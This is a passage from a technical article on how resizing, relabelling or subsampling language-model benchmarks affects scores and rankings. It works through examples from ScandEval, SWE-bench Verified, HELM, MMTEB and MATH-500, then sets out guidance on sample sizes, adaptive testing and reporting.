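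In the restaurant-review example, a random half of the 4,096 test items gives a score within about 1.4 points of the original score 95 percent of the time, after applying the finite population correction. If a model scores 75 percent on the resized version and 70 percent on the original, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A gap of half a point is weaker evidence that the versions do not differ systematically, because an unlucky draw can hide a systematic difference of two points. Testing more models hardly helps, because a draw of easier items raises nearly all their scores together.

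### Dropped questions and merged labels

ScandEval's version of ScandiQA leaves out the questions that the accompanying text does not answer. If these make up a share *u* of the full dataset, then

full score = (1 − *u*) × score on answerable questions + *u* × score on unanswerable questions

Suppose *u* is 20 percent. A cautious model gets 70 percent of the answerable questions right and correctly declines to answer 80 percent of the unanswerable ones. An eager model gets 74 percent of the answerable questions right but declines only 10 percent of the unanswerable ones. The eager model leads by 4 points on the resized version, but the cautious model leads on the full dataset, 72.0 percent to 61.2 percent. Adding more answerable questions to the resized version would not reveal this reversal. The resized training split also lacks unanswerable questions, so fine-tuning on it does not train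 a model to decline to answer.

The full ScandiQA is also adapted from another dataset, MKQA, which contains 10,000 questions and short answers that people translated into 26 languages. MKQA has no accompanying texts, so Nielsen added a paragraph to each question and machine-translated the paragraph. He discarded a question if none of the expected forms of its answer appeared in the translated paragraph. A model can find the answer to a ScandiQA question in the paragraph, but a model given only the MKQA question has to know the answer already. Scores on the two datasets therefore measure different abilities, even though the questions are the same.

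Merging labels can also reverse the ranking of two models. SST5, a set of sentences from English film reviews, originally had five labels, from very negative to very positive. To match ScandEval's other sentiment datasets, Nielsen and colleagues merged "very negative" with "negative" and "very positive" with "positive". The table shows how this could affect two imaginary models on 1,000 sentences.

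| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the right label | 540 | 560 |
| Right direction, wrong strength | 240 | 160 |
| Any other mistake | 220 | 280 |
| Accuracy with five labels | 54% | 56% |
| Accuracy with three labels | 78% | 72% |

An evaluator who has stored a model's five-label predictions can merge them later and calculate the three-label accuracy. Three-label predictions can't be converted back to five labels, because they don't record how strong the sentiment is. Published SST5 results also usually give accuracy, while ScandEval's main measure for sentiment is the Matthews correlation coefficient. If the five original labels are equally common, a model that always answers "positive" has a three-label accuracy of 40 percent and a Matthews coefficient of zero.

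The labels for named entity recognition were changed in a similar way. The Swedish dataset SUC 3 distinguishes nine kinds of name, which Nielsen reduced to persons, places, organisations and a miscellaneous class that covers animals, events, myths, products, works and everything else. A model that mistakes a product for an event makes an error under the original labels but not under the new ones. Nielsen also reports a second score that ignores the miscellaneous class. This score is somewhat closer to what one could calculate from the original labels, because it excludes the class into which most of them were merged.

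Sometimes a suite replaces a dataset but keeps the task's name. In 2023, ScandEval tested Danish named entities on DaNE. The 2024 version uses DANSK, which covers a wider range of texts. Nielsen and colleagues also replaced the Faroese named-entity dataset and switched from the Norwegian ScandiQA to NorQuAD, which has much longer passages. One model's "Danish named entities" score from 2023 and another model's score from 2024 therefore come from two unrelated sets of sentences.

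### A subset that humans selected

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of the 2,294 software-repair tasks in SWE-bench, but it is not a random subsample. OpenAI, which published it in 2024, asked professional developers to check 1,699 of the tasks for descriptions too vague to work from and automatic tests that would reject a valid solution. These and other problems ruled out 68.3 percent of the reviewed tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the about 540 that remained, keeping as many of the hardest as it could.

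In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI reports that GPT-4o's best score rose from 16 percent on the original benchmark to 33.2 percent on the 500-task Verified version. If those tasks had been a random subsample of the original, the margin of error for a model that scored 16 percent on the original would have been only 2.8 points, about a sixth of the observed gap.

The two scores also allow a rough estimate for the tasks that OpenAI ruled out. If the reviewed tasks were typical of the whole benchmark, and the 500 typical of those that passed, then the score *x* on the rejected tasks satisfies

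0.317 × 33.2 + 0.683 × *x* = 16

This gives about 8 percent, a quarter of the score on the accepted tasks. Some of that shortfall occurred because tests rejected correct solutions, so the original benchmark understated how often the model could repair software. But vague requests are also a normal part of a developer's work, and the selected tasks contain fewer of them. The original tasks with vague descriptions but sound tests would be a better measure than the selected tasks of how an agent copes with unclear instructions.

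Selecting tasks may not affect all models equally. An agent that is unusually good at guessing what a vague description means loses that advantage on SWE-bench Verified. A fixed rule such as "divide the score by two" could therefore be badly wrong for a different model, and it fails for any model that scores close to 100 percent on the selected tasks.

### Five subjects or 57

A suite can also drop whole parts of a dataset. The original HELM tested models on only five of MMLU's 57 subjects: abstract algebra, college chemistry, computer security, econometrics and US foreign policy. In *HELM Lite*, a lightweight successor, Liang, Mai and colleagues kept the same five "for efficiency". They also used five of the 162 tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, and five source languages for translation.

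HELM's five MMLU subjects have 514 questions. A random sample of 514 from the full 14,042 would estimate the full score with a margin of error of about 4 points at 70 percent accuracy. But these questions come from particular subjects, so that margin does not apply. Suppose a model gets 50 percent right in quantitative subjects and 80 percent in all others. Three of the five subjects (algebra, chemistry and econometrics) are quantitative, so the model averages 62 percent across the five. If a third of the full test is quantitative, its full score is 70 percent. A second model that gets 66 percent right in every subject would beat the first on the five subjects and lose to it on the full test.

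HELM later added a separate leaderboard that covers every test question in all 57 subjects. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang (2024) warn that its scores often differ from those in HELM Lite because the subjects differ. The new leaderboard lists accuracy by subject, so readers can isolate this effect without running any models, by comparing a model's average on the five subjects in HELM Lite with its average on all 57.

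The project also shows how far two scores can differ when the subjects are the same. Mai and Liang compared their MMLU scores for 25 models with those the developers had published. The scores differed by 1.6 points on average, and the largest difference was 5.0 points, for Claude 2.1. All eight models available only through a provider's service scored lower in HELM, by an average of 3.1 points, while 13 of the 17 open models scored higher, a pattern that is unlikely to be due to chance.

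Much of this probably comes from the prompts. Some developers used more elaborate prompts than the usual five solved examples. Google, for instance, reported 90.0 percent for Gemini Ultra with a special method and 83.7 percent with the standard one. There were also problems on HELM's side. Claude 3 tended to answer in full sentences when HELM required a single letter, so Mai and Liang had to add an instruction for it. Similarly, Nielsen and colleagues found that asking for an answer "in max 3 words" drastically improved question-answering scores in ScandEval.

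These effects can change the ranking of models as easily as resizing can. Claude Instant and Qwen1.5 32B both scored 73.4 percent on MMLU according to their developers, but 68.8 and 74.4 percent in HELM. A reader who compares a ScandEval score with a developer's score on the original dataset may therefore attribute a gap to the smaller test set when it comes from the prompt. To measure the effect of resizing alone, the evaluator has to run both versions of the dataset with the same prompts, examples and scoring program.

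### Fewer documents, fewer wrong answers

In a search task, the score can rise even if the queries, their correct documents and the measure all stay the same. Many search benchmarks use a measure called nDCG@10, which rewards a model for placing correct documents near the top of its first ten results. For a query with one correct document at rank *r*, the score is

1/log₂(*r* + 1)

if *r* is at most 10, and zero otherwise. First place earns 1, second place 0.63 and sixth place 0.36.

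Suppose a model ranks the correct document sixth in a collection of 50,000. A suite then keeps that document and a random twentieth of the others, about 2,500. Each of the five wrong documents ranked above it has a 5 percent chance of staying, so the chance that all five disappear is 0.95⁵, or 77 percent. If they do, the correct document moves to first place, although the model has not changed. The table gives the average score for this model and for a better one that ranks only one wrong document above the correct one.

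| Wrong documents above the correct one | Full collection | Random twentieth | Small collection that keeps these wrong documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

After the random cut, the better model still leads on average, but its lead falls from 0.27 to 0.07, and detecting a lead that small would take many more queries. Keeping the wrong documents that mislead the models avoids both problems.

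### Small collections in practice

HAKARI-Bench's *NanoMTEB-Scandinavian* is a set of seven small search tasks in Danish, Norwegian and Swedish. One uses DanFEVER, a Danish fact-checking dataset, to test whether a model can find the encyclopedia passage that confirms or refutes a claim. The small version has 200 claims and 2,522 passages. HAKARI-Bench's *NanoMTEB-Scandinavian / dan_fever* reports that BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, puts the correct passage in its first ten results for 198 of the 200 claims. An embedding model with 270 million parameters does so for 194.

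At this level the task can hardly distinguish between good systems. The embedding model trails BM25 by four claims, and a better system could beat BM25 by at most two. HAKARI-Bench recommends the task as a check that a system handles Danish names and exact wording, not as a demanding test.

Besides the small collection, shared wording could also help explain the high scores. The claims often repeat names and dates from the passages, which would help a keyword search in a collection of any size.

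| Task | Documents | BM25 (nDCG@10) | Embedding model (nDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish claims and evidence (DanFEVER) | 2,522 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Danish regional news | 2,048 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Swedish news | 2,046 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Norwegian encyclopedia | 1,300 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Norwegian short answers | 1,048 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Swedish public-service questions | 511 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Danish replies on Twitter | 262 | 0.24 | 0.62 |

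The smallest collection is among the hardest for BM25, because a useful reply to a tweet may share no words with it. The number of documents is therefore a poor guide to which of two datasets is harder. It matters a great deal when comparing two versions of the same dataset, however, because the claims and the passages that answer them stay the same. Finding out how much of both systems' success is due to the missing passages would require running them on the full DanFEVER collection.

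### Does keeping the hard documents preserve the score?

For this reason, the text-embedding benchmark MMTEB keeps the 250 highest-ranked documents for each query. To choose that number, Enevoldsen and colleagues tested seven embedding models on Natural Questions, which has one correct document per query, and TREC-COVID, which has more than 500. They tested each dataset with 2, 5, 10, 50, 100 and 500 documents per query, and with the whole collection.

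On Natural Questions, the seven models ranked in the same order even when each query had only two documents, one correct and one wrong. But with so few wrong documents, their scores were far higher than on the full collection. Cutting a dataset can therefore preserve the ranking of models while making their scores incomparable with the originals.

On TREC-COVID, however, the order of the models became unstable at 100 documents per query and kept changing as the number fell. Scores moved up and down instead of rising steadily. This is plausible for a dataset with so many correct documents, because shrinking the collection removes correct documents as well as wrong ones. Enevoldsen and colleagues concluded that scores and ranks are stable above 100 documents and chose 250 to be cautious.

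Their evidence supports the method for embedding models like those they tested. It is weaker for the choice of 250, because that number lies between two tested values and both datasets are in English, while most of MMTEB is not.

Scores on the resized dataset also depend heavily on which models pick the documents. If only model A picks them, every wrong document that A ranks highly stays in the collection, but some of those that model B ranks highly are removed, which raises B's score but not A's. In the test with seven models, e5-large-v2 alone made the selection, and it was one of the seven. For the final benchmark, Enevoldsen and colleagues combined the documents picked by BM25 and two embedding models of very different sizes. This reduces the advantage for other models but cannot remove it, because a new kind of model may rank different wrong documents highly, and those may be gone.

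In the new English version of the benchmark, removing datasets changed the ranking of models more than shrinking them did. When Enevoldsen and colleagues replaced the old datasets with smaller versions, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the old one. They then removed datasets whose results they could predict from the others, as well as Natural Questions and MS MARCO, a large collection of web searches, because developers often train on these two. The correlation fell to 0.90. Three small English models did worse on the new version, probably because they had been trained on Natural Questions and MS MARCO.

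These correlations suggest that a conversion between the scores on the two versions may be possible, but someone still has to work it out.

For clustering tasks, where a model has to group similar texts, Enevoldsen and colleagues kept only about 4 percent of the documents in most datasets. Across nine datasets and 13 models, the model rankings on the reduced datasets had an average correlation of 0.96 with those on the originals. When the researchers based the ranks on statistically significant differences, the average was 0.92, and the correlation for one dataset of Reddit posts fell to 0.74.

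### Old training items in the new test set

Redrawing the splits can put items that a model has already learned from into its test set. The effect on the score is

inflation = share of test items seen × (score on seen items − score on unseen items)

The resized AngryTweets test set probably contains tweets from the original training split. If ScandEval started from the release on Hugging Face, at least 49 percent of its test tweets came from that split. Suppose a developer has already fine-tuned a Danish sentiment model on the original training split, and the model correctly classifies 90 percent of the tweets it has seen and 65 percent of new ones. It would score about 77 percent on the resized dataset, 12 points higher than on new tweets alone. A model without that training would not gain these points, so the overlap could also rank a worse model above a better one.

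EuroEval now asks contributors to respect existing splits, but this does not remove the overlap from versions it drew earlier. Whether that overlap matters depends on each model's training history, which leaderboards rarely record.

The small version of DanFEVER has the same weakness. HAKARI-Bench took its 200 test claims from the original training split and lists the overlap between training and evaluation data as "not audited". It advises developers to remove these claims and their passages from training data. Developers who trained a search model on DanFEVER before the small version existed could not have followed that advice.

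MATH-500 was made by moving problems the opposite way, from test to training. The original MATH dataset has 7,500 training and 5,000 test problems from school mathematics competitions. To get more training problems, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) moved 4,500 of the test problems into the training split. The remaining 500, selected uniformly at random, became MATH-500.

The MATH-500 test set is a random subsample of the 5,000 original test problems. If a model has trained on none of those problems and scores 70 percent on MATH-500, that score estimates its score on the original test set with a margin of error of 3.8 points. The two versions are hard to compare because of the new training split.

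| Training problems | Score on the original 5,000 test problems | Score on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None, or the original 7,500 | valid | valid, with a wider margin |
| The enlarged split of 12,000 | inflated, since the model has seen 90 percent of them | valid |
| All 12,500 | invalid | invalid |
| Unknown | uncertain | uncertain |

If a model trained on the enlarged split correctly answers 95 percent of the problems it has seen and 70 percent of new ones, it would score 92.5 percent on the original test set and about 70 percent on MATH-500. A reader who did not know about the training might conclude that MATH-500 is much harder than the original, although the problems are equally hard on average.

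Both versions have been on the public internet for years, so the last row applies to many large language models. A score on either version may be too high, and the share of problems a model has seen may differ between the two.

### Are the original splits the right standard?

The original score comes from a published split, which is itself only one of many ways to divide the items. In *We Need to Talk about Standard Splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) examined nine part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Each tagger had been reported as the best to date on the same standard split of a collection of newspaper text. Gorman and Bedrick reproduced those results on that split, but some of the rankings did not hold reliably when they retrained and retested the taggers on randomly drawn splits.

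They recommend random splits for comparing systems. Their result also means that if a redrawn dataset and the original rank systems differently, the redraw is not necessarily at fault. A system's lead on the original may have depended on the particular sentences in its test set, especially after researchers spent years keeping the designs that did well on them.

Søgaard and colleagues (2021) replied in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* that random splits are too optimistic too. A random split makes the test items as similar as possible to the training items, but a model in use has to handle texts written later or elsewhere. They also tried deliberately unfavourable splits, such as training on short sentences and testing on long ones. Across several language tasks, even the worst splits they could make often gave lower error rates than newly collected data of the same kind. They prefer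 several independently collected test sets or, where those are too expensive, several unfavourable splits.

The two papers address different questions. Several random splits are a good way to test whether one system's lead depends on a lucky choice of items, but they cannot show how well either system will do next year. Redrawing an old dataset once, as ScandEval probably did with AngryTweets, helps little with either question, because it replaces one fixed split with another.

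Whether the scores are comparable depends mainly on how the creators made the original split. If they separated the splits by date, author or newspaper article, a redraw usually makes the test easier for fine-tuned models. Prompted models gain much less, since their prompts include only a few training items that resemble the test items. The redraw can therefore favour fine-tuned encoders over prompted generative models even though neither has changed.

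### When to compare the two scores

A direct comparison is sound under four conditions:

1. The suite drew the resized test set at random from the original test split.
2. Both versions use the same labels and the same measure, and in search tasks the same document collection.
3. The evaluators used the same prompts and scoring program, and any fine-tuned model learned from the same training items.
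4. The model has not trained on test items from either version.

The margin for a random subsample then covers the remaining difference. This step needs no margin if whoever evaluated the model on the original dataset published its answer to each item, because readers can then rescore the model on the kept items and see exactly how the score changes. HELM's published predictions make this possible for MMLU.

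If the second or third condition fails, or if the suite selected the items by a rule, the evaluator can run several reference models on both versions. They should use the same procedure for every run and choose models similar to the one they want to assess. Suppose five reference models give these scores.

| Reference model | Resized version | Original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 53% |
| 2 | 65% | 59% |
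| 3 | 70% | 62% |
| 4 | 75% | 69% |
| 5 | 80% | 72% |

The straight line that fits them best is

original score = 0.96 × resized score − 4.2

A sixth model with 72 percent on the resized version would therefore score about 64.9 percent on the original. The reference models scatter around the line by about one point, and with five of them the prediction has a 95 percent margin of 3.8 points. With 20 models and the same scatter, the margin would be about 2.4 points. If the margin is too wide for the decision, the evaluator has to run the sixth model on the original as well.

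The line is useful only within the range of the reference models' scores. If a model scores 95 percent on the resized version, the items that separated the reference models may be too easy for it, so extending the line to its score is a guess. The reference models' training data must also not overlap with the test items. If two of the models had trained on half of the resized test set, their scores would shift the line away from the one that fits the other models.

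A wide scatter around the line means that the two versions rank models differently, as they might if some models decline unanswerable questions and others guess. Two models with the same resized score can then have very different original scores, so no conversion between the versions will be accurate. The evaluator should treat them as separate benchmarks.

The same applies to a suite that has swapped one dataset for another under the same task name, and to a model trained on the test items of one version but not the other. A model trained on the enlarged MATH split has no valid score on the original 5,000 problems, no matter how many reference models the evaluator runs. Its MATH-500 score can be compared only with other models' scores on those 500 problems.

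## How should a resized benchmark be built and reported?

Designers should choose the size of a resized test set based on the smallest gap between models that would change a decision. Suppose a company will replace its review classifier only if a new one is at least two percentage points more accurate. If the two models disagree on 21 percent of items, detecting that gap reliably takes about 4,100 test items, twice the standard EuroEval test size. A designer who knows this in advance can look for more items, settle for detecting only larger gaps, or warn users that the dataset is too small for this purpose.

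1. State the smallest gap that matters, and whether it concerns one dataset or the average over the suite.
2. Run a small pilot to estimate how often the models disagree and how often each one changes its own answers.
3. Calculate how many items it takes to detect the gap.
4. If the budget covers the whole original test split, use all of it.
5. Otherwise, spend the budget on different items first, and on repeated answers only when the items run out.

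Official guidance supports the third step. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends calculating the number of items from statistical power where possible. It was written for independent evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The guidance sets no minimum number of items and leaves open whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice.

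### More items or more answers per item?

Suppose a suite has ten datasets and can afford 40,000 calls to each model, or 4,000 per dataset. It can put 4,000 items to the model once, or fewer items several times. With *n* items and *K* answers to each, the gap between two models has a variance of

(data variance + prediction variance/*K*)/*n*

Data variance measures how much the models' true gap differs from item to item, and prediction variance measures how much their answers change between runs. The table uses assumed values of 0.05 for data variance and 0.16 for prediction variance, which add up to 0.21, the total variance for a typical pair of models with 70 percent accuracy.

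| Test items | Answers per item | Standard error of the gap (points) | Gap detected 80% of the time (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 0.72 | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.95 | 2.7 |
| 400 | 10 | 1.28 | 3.6 |

For a fixed number of calls, collecting one answer per item always gives the most precise estimate. With 4,000 calls and *K* answers per item, the number of items *n* is 4,000/*K*, so the variance is (*K* × data variance + prediction variance)/4,000, which never falls as *K* increases.

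Collecting several answers per item becomes worthwhile when a dataset has no more items. If one of the ten datasets has only 1,000 items, the smallest detectable gap is 4.1 points with one answer per item and 2.7 points with four. Even with unlimited answers, it would not fall below 2.0 points. Wang gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, where two versions of a model in training attempted all 500 tasks. With one answer per task, the gap had a *z* value of 1.7, which is not significant. Averaging each task's results over five successive checkpoints raised *z* to 3.5.

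Each dataset needs its own pilot, because datasets with the same average score can have different kinds of noise. Keller and colleagues found that a group of models averaged about 83 percent on each of two BIG-bench Hard tasks, reading small tables and judging whether arguments are valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each argument question, but their performance varied more across the table questions. Collecting several answers to each question would therefore reduce noise more on the argument task.

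The pilot should estimate prediction noise within each item and then average over items. This is much more precise than comparing only the overall scores of a few runs. In Wang's simulation with 100 items and five answers per item, estimates from the overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the within-item estimates.

The rule of one answer per item assumes that another item costs no more than another answer. In a multilingual suite, a translator may have to check every new item. If *c* is the cost of preparing an item, divided by the cost of collecting one answer to it from all the models, the best number of answers is

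*K* = √(*c* × prediction variance/data variance)

With the variances above and *c* = 5, that is four answers per item.

Repeated runs also have uses that this formula leaves out. Fine-tuned models need several runs because one unlucky seed can shift the whole score. For agents, consistency may matter as much as accuracy. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that evaluators should run every task several times, and the researchers used five runs in their own study. If an agent always fails the same tasks, users can give those tasks to someone else. An agent that fails different tasks each time is harder to work around, and a single run cannot distinguish the two.

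A suite could also save calls by running fewer datasets. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, selected datasets by measurable features of the data, without using model results. One of their methods starts with the most unusual dataset and keeps adding the one least like those already chosen. On 112 datasets of time series, such as sensor readings, their best selection of five produced a model ranking that had a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking from the full set. On 30 datasets for recommender systems, selection was hardly better than choosing at random. The approach depends on datasets with similar features ranking models similarly, which a new suite's designers would have to check. It also doesn't help users who need a score on an omitted dataset.

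### When testing is cheap, keep the full test set

For many datasets, capping the test set saves too little money to justify the lost precision. One pass through Jentoft's original 10,487 test items, at 1,000 tokens each and $1 per million tokens, costs about $10.50, compared with $2 for the resized version. Using the original reduces the margin of error for a model with 70 percent accuracy from 2.0 points to 0.9. The score is also directly comparable with published results on the original if the labels, prompts and scoring are the same.

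The full test set can be the better choice even for fine-tuned models. One ScandEval round of fine-tuning takes at least as much compute as scoring 8,640 items. At that minimum, ten rounds with 2,048 test items use as much compute as scoring about 107,000 items, while five rounds with all 10,487 use as much as scoring about 96,000. If training noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the five rounds also have a smaller margin of error, 2.0 points instead of 2.3. The ten rounds are more precise only if that standard deviation is about 3 points or more.

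Full test sets are also useful for measuring results on a rare class or a single subject, since a cap that barely affects the overall score may leave only a handful of relevant items. But they cost more to run. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 per run, all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would cost $920 per model, compared with $92 for the 50-task version. A suite can compromise by using a small test set during development and the full one for the published result.

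### Stratified sampling

If a cap is necessary, stratified sampling can remove some of the luck from the draw, because each subject or other group keeps its share of the items. The score then has a variance of

[sum over groups of *w* × *p*(1 − *p*)]/*n*

where *w* is a group's share of the full dataset and *p* is the model's accuracy in that group. An ordinary random sample has an additional variance of

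[sum over groups of *w* × (*p* − overall accuracy)²]/*n*

The gain from stratifying therefore depends on how much accuracy differs between groups. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of the items right in the easy half of a test and 50 percent in the hard half. With 1,000 items, stratifying reduces the margin of error from 2.8 points to 2.6, the same effect as adding 235 random items. If the accuracies are 75 and 65 percent, stratifying has the same effect as adding only 12 items.

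Stratifying usually adds even less precision to comparisons between models. If model A leads model B by two points in both groups, the mix of groups has no effect on the gap, so stratifying does not make it more precise. Even if A leads by 12 points in one group and trails by 8 in the other, and the models disagree on 21 percent of items, stratifying removes only about 5 percent of the gap's variance.

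The groups also have to reflect how difficult the questions are for models, which a benchmark's creators may misjudge. Keller and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each GPQA-Diamond question from the answers of 22 models. These estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models, so a designer would do better to stratify this benchmark by subject than by those labels.

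A designer sometimes wants to report a separate score for a small group and so draws more items from it than its share allows. The overall score must then weight each group by its share of the full dataset. Suppose legal questions make up 10 percent of a dataset, and the designer draws 500 of them and 500 others. If a model gets 60 percent of the legal questions and 80 percent of the others right, the correct estimate for the full dataset is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 80, or 78 percent, rather than the unweighted average of 70 percent. Compared with a proportional draw of 1,000, the margin of error for legal questions falls from 9.6 points to 4.3, while the overall margin rises from 2.5 to 3.2.

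### Adaptive testing

Adaptive testing goes further by choosing different items for each model during the test. The idea comes from school and university exams, where easy questions are of little use for measuring strong students. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language models, using the answers of 102 earlier models to estimate each item's difficulty *b* and sharpness *a*, as tinyBenchmarks does.

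The test then proceeds in a loop. From the answers so far, the program estimates the model's ability. For every unused item, it calculates the probability *P* that a model of this ability would answer correctly, and then the item's information:

information = *a*² × *P*(1 − *P*)

An adaptive test gives the model the item that is most informative at its current ability estimate, updates the estimate and repeats. The next item tends to be harder after a correct answer and easier after a mistake. For a model with ability 0, an item with discrimination *a* = 2 and difficulty 0 provides 1 unit of information. If the item's difficulty were 2, the model would almost certainly fail, and the item would provide only 0.07. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so 25 items of the first kind give about the same standard error as 350 of the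 second.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on pretraining checkpoints of six language models, using six benchmarks. They ranked the checkpoints on one benchmark, then ranked them by accuracy on another benchmark for the same skill, and measured how many places apart each checkpoint's two ranks were.

| Items | Random items, accuracy | Random items, estimated ability | Adaptive items, estimated ability |
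|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Much of the improvement comes from replacing accuracy with estimated ability, which an evaluator can also do with a fixed random subset. With 500 items, adaptive selection has almost no further effect on this measure, but it still makes scores much steadier from one checkpoint to the next. Fluctuation measured 4.9 for adaptive items, compared with 10.9 for random items scored by ability. On MMLU, Hofmann and colleagues report a better ranking and less fluctuation with fifty times fewer items. The method also avoids most mislabelled questions, since these separate strong and weak models poorly. A random draw of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive selection of the same size.

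The number of items can also vary. On HellaSwag, one model needed about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through to reach the same precision. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tests both a fixed number of items and a target precision on medical questions.

*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) extended adaptive testing to tasks with partial credit, such as summaries and translations. Its program ranks several models together. It stops testing models whose order is already clear, uses the remaining tests on models that are close in rank, and reports a tie if it cannot separate them. In trials with four new models at a time, it used 2 percent of the items and reached a Kendall's τ of 0.75 with the full ranking, compared with 0.62 for random sampling with the same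 amount of testing. About one pair in eight was therefore in the wrong order. But the orders it marked as confident were right 99 percent of the time, so nearly all the errors were in pairs it had marked as uncertain.

These savings don't account for the work of estimating the items' difficulty. Balkır and colleagues calculate that it takes about 70 model evaluations on a dataset to make up for that work. The estimates also go out of date as models improve, and, like the results from ChartAct's pilot models, they provide little information about items that every earlier model failed. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes a stopping rule that needs no difficulty estimates.

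Adaptive testing also makes models harder to compare. Two models that answered different items cannot be compared item by item, and their ability scores are comparable only if both come from the same difficulty estimates. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) add that giving items one at a time takes longer than sending them all at once, and that telling similar models apart may require almost the full benchmark. They recommend logging every item each model received. Adaptive testing therefore suits a developer who checks one model hundreds of times during training better than it suits a public leaderboard, where a fixed test set lets anyone compare any two models.

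### Drawing and naming the new splits

For a fixed test set, a few rules keep the new version as close as possible to the original.

1. Remove duplicates before drawing. If an item appears in both the training and the test split, delete the training copy, so that the test split stays as its creators published it. If the test split contains the same item twice, keep one copy and report how many were removed.
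2. Take test items only from the original test split, training items only from the original training split, and validation items from the original validation split if there is one.
3. Shuffle the test split once and take items from the top. A later, larger version then contains the smaller one, and models already tested only have to answer the added items.
4. Publish the random seed, the exact release of the original dataset and the identifier of every item. The seed alone may not reproduce the draw if the order of the source file or the shuffling software changes.

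The first 500 rows of an unshuffled file are not a random sample. If the file is sorted by subject, those rows may leave out most of the subjects.

The second rule can make it harder to detect small differences between models when a dataset is small. The Hugging Face release of AngryTweets has 1,047 test tweets. If two models disagree at a typical rate, a test set of that size can detect a gap of 4.0 points between them, while ScandEval's 2,048 tweets can detect one of 2.8. A designer who moves training tweets into the test set should mark them and report the score on them separately. At 70 percent accuracy, chance will rarely produce a difference of more than 4 points between the roughly 1,000 original test tweets and the 1,000 moved ones. If a model does much better on the moved tweets, it may have seen their labels.

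As a rule of thumb, the International Network's guidance advises evaluators who adjust prompts and settings to do so on 70 to 80 percent of the items and to keep the other 20 to 30 percent for the final score. A footnote explains that the number of items available for tuning matters more than their share. If 256 items are enough to choose a prompt, the rest of EuroEval's 2,304 validation and test items can therefore go to the test set. Following the percentages would leave only about 460 to 690 items for the final score, too few to detect gaps smaller than 5 to 6 points. Whatever the sizes of the sets, the guidance also says that they must not overlap and that nobody should look at the final one while tuning.

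The resized dataset also needs its own name and version number. The International Network recommends version numbers with three parts, such as 1.0.0. The first part changes when the evaluation's design changes, the second when something is added or adjusted, and the third when errors are corrected. Under this scheme, drawing a new sample or merging labels would make it version 2.0.0. Even correcting ten labels in a set of 2,048 can move a score by half a point.

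### What to report

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide to voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, for comment. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Princeton University, it distinguishes prediction noise from data noise and suggests that evaluators consider publishing item-level results alongside the overall score. The International Network, which builds on the draft, asks for a standard error or an interval with every result.

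For a resized dataset, a report also has to show what the designer changed. The table gives an example for the restaurant reviews.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Name and version | Restaurant Reviews Small 1.0.0 |
| Test items | 2,048 of 4,096, drawn at random from the original test split |
| Training items | 1,024 of 12,000 |
| Validation items | 256 of 1,000 |
| Answers per item | 1 |
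| Scores | A 73.2%, B 70.3% |
| Items only one model got right | A 240, B 180 |
| Gap, with paired 95% interval | 2.9 points (1.0 to 4.9) |
| What the interval refers to | similar reviews, not just the original 4,096 |
| Smallest gap detected 80% of the time | 2.8 points |

A leaderboard cannot replace the paired intervals with one error bar per model. Wang describes two similar models that both differ greatly from a third. The gap between the similar two is much less noisy than the gap between either of them and the third, so no single error bar per model fits both comparisons. He recommends that leaderboards publish each model's result on every item, ideally for several answers per item, so that readers can compare any two models. If the questions must stay secret to keep them out of training data, the maintainers can still publish item numbers and whether each model was right.

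*evalci*, a free Python library, calculates most of these figures from a table with one row per answer. Each row has an item identifier, a model name and a score, with optional columns for the subject and the repeat number. The library can read output from HELM and lm-evaluation-harness, another common evaluation tool. One command compares two models and returns the gap, a paired interval, a significance test and the number of items. When items have several answers, another function resamples each item's answers together, as in Indeed's method.

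The library also calculates how many items a comparison needs, but its standard formula treats the two models' results as unpaired. To detect a difference between scores of 70 and 72 percent, that formula gives about 8,100 items, while a paired comparison with 21 percent disagreement needs about 4,100. A simulation option can account for the same items being hard for both models, though the documentation describes that setting as only indicative. A designer with pilot data will get a better estimate from the measured disagreement rate.
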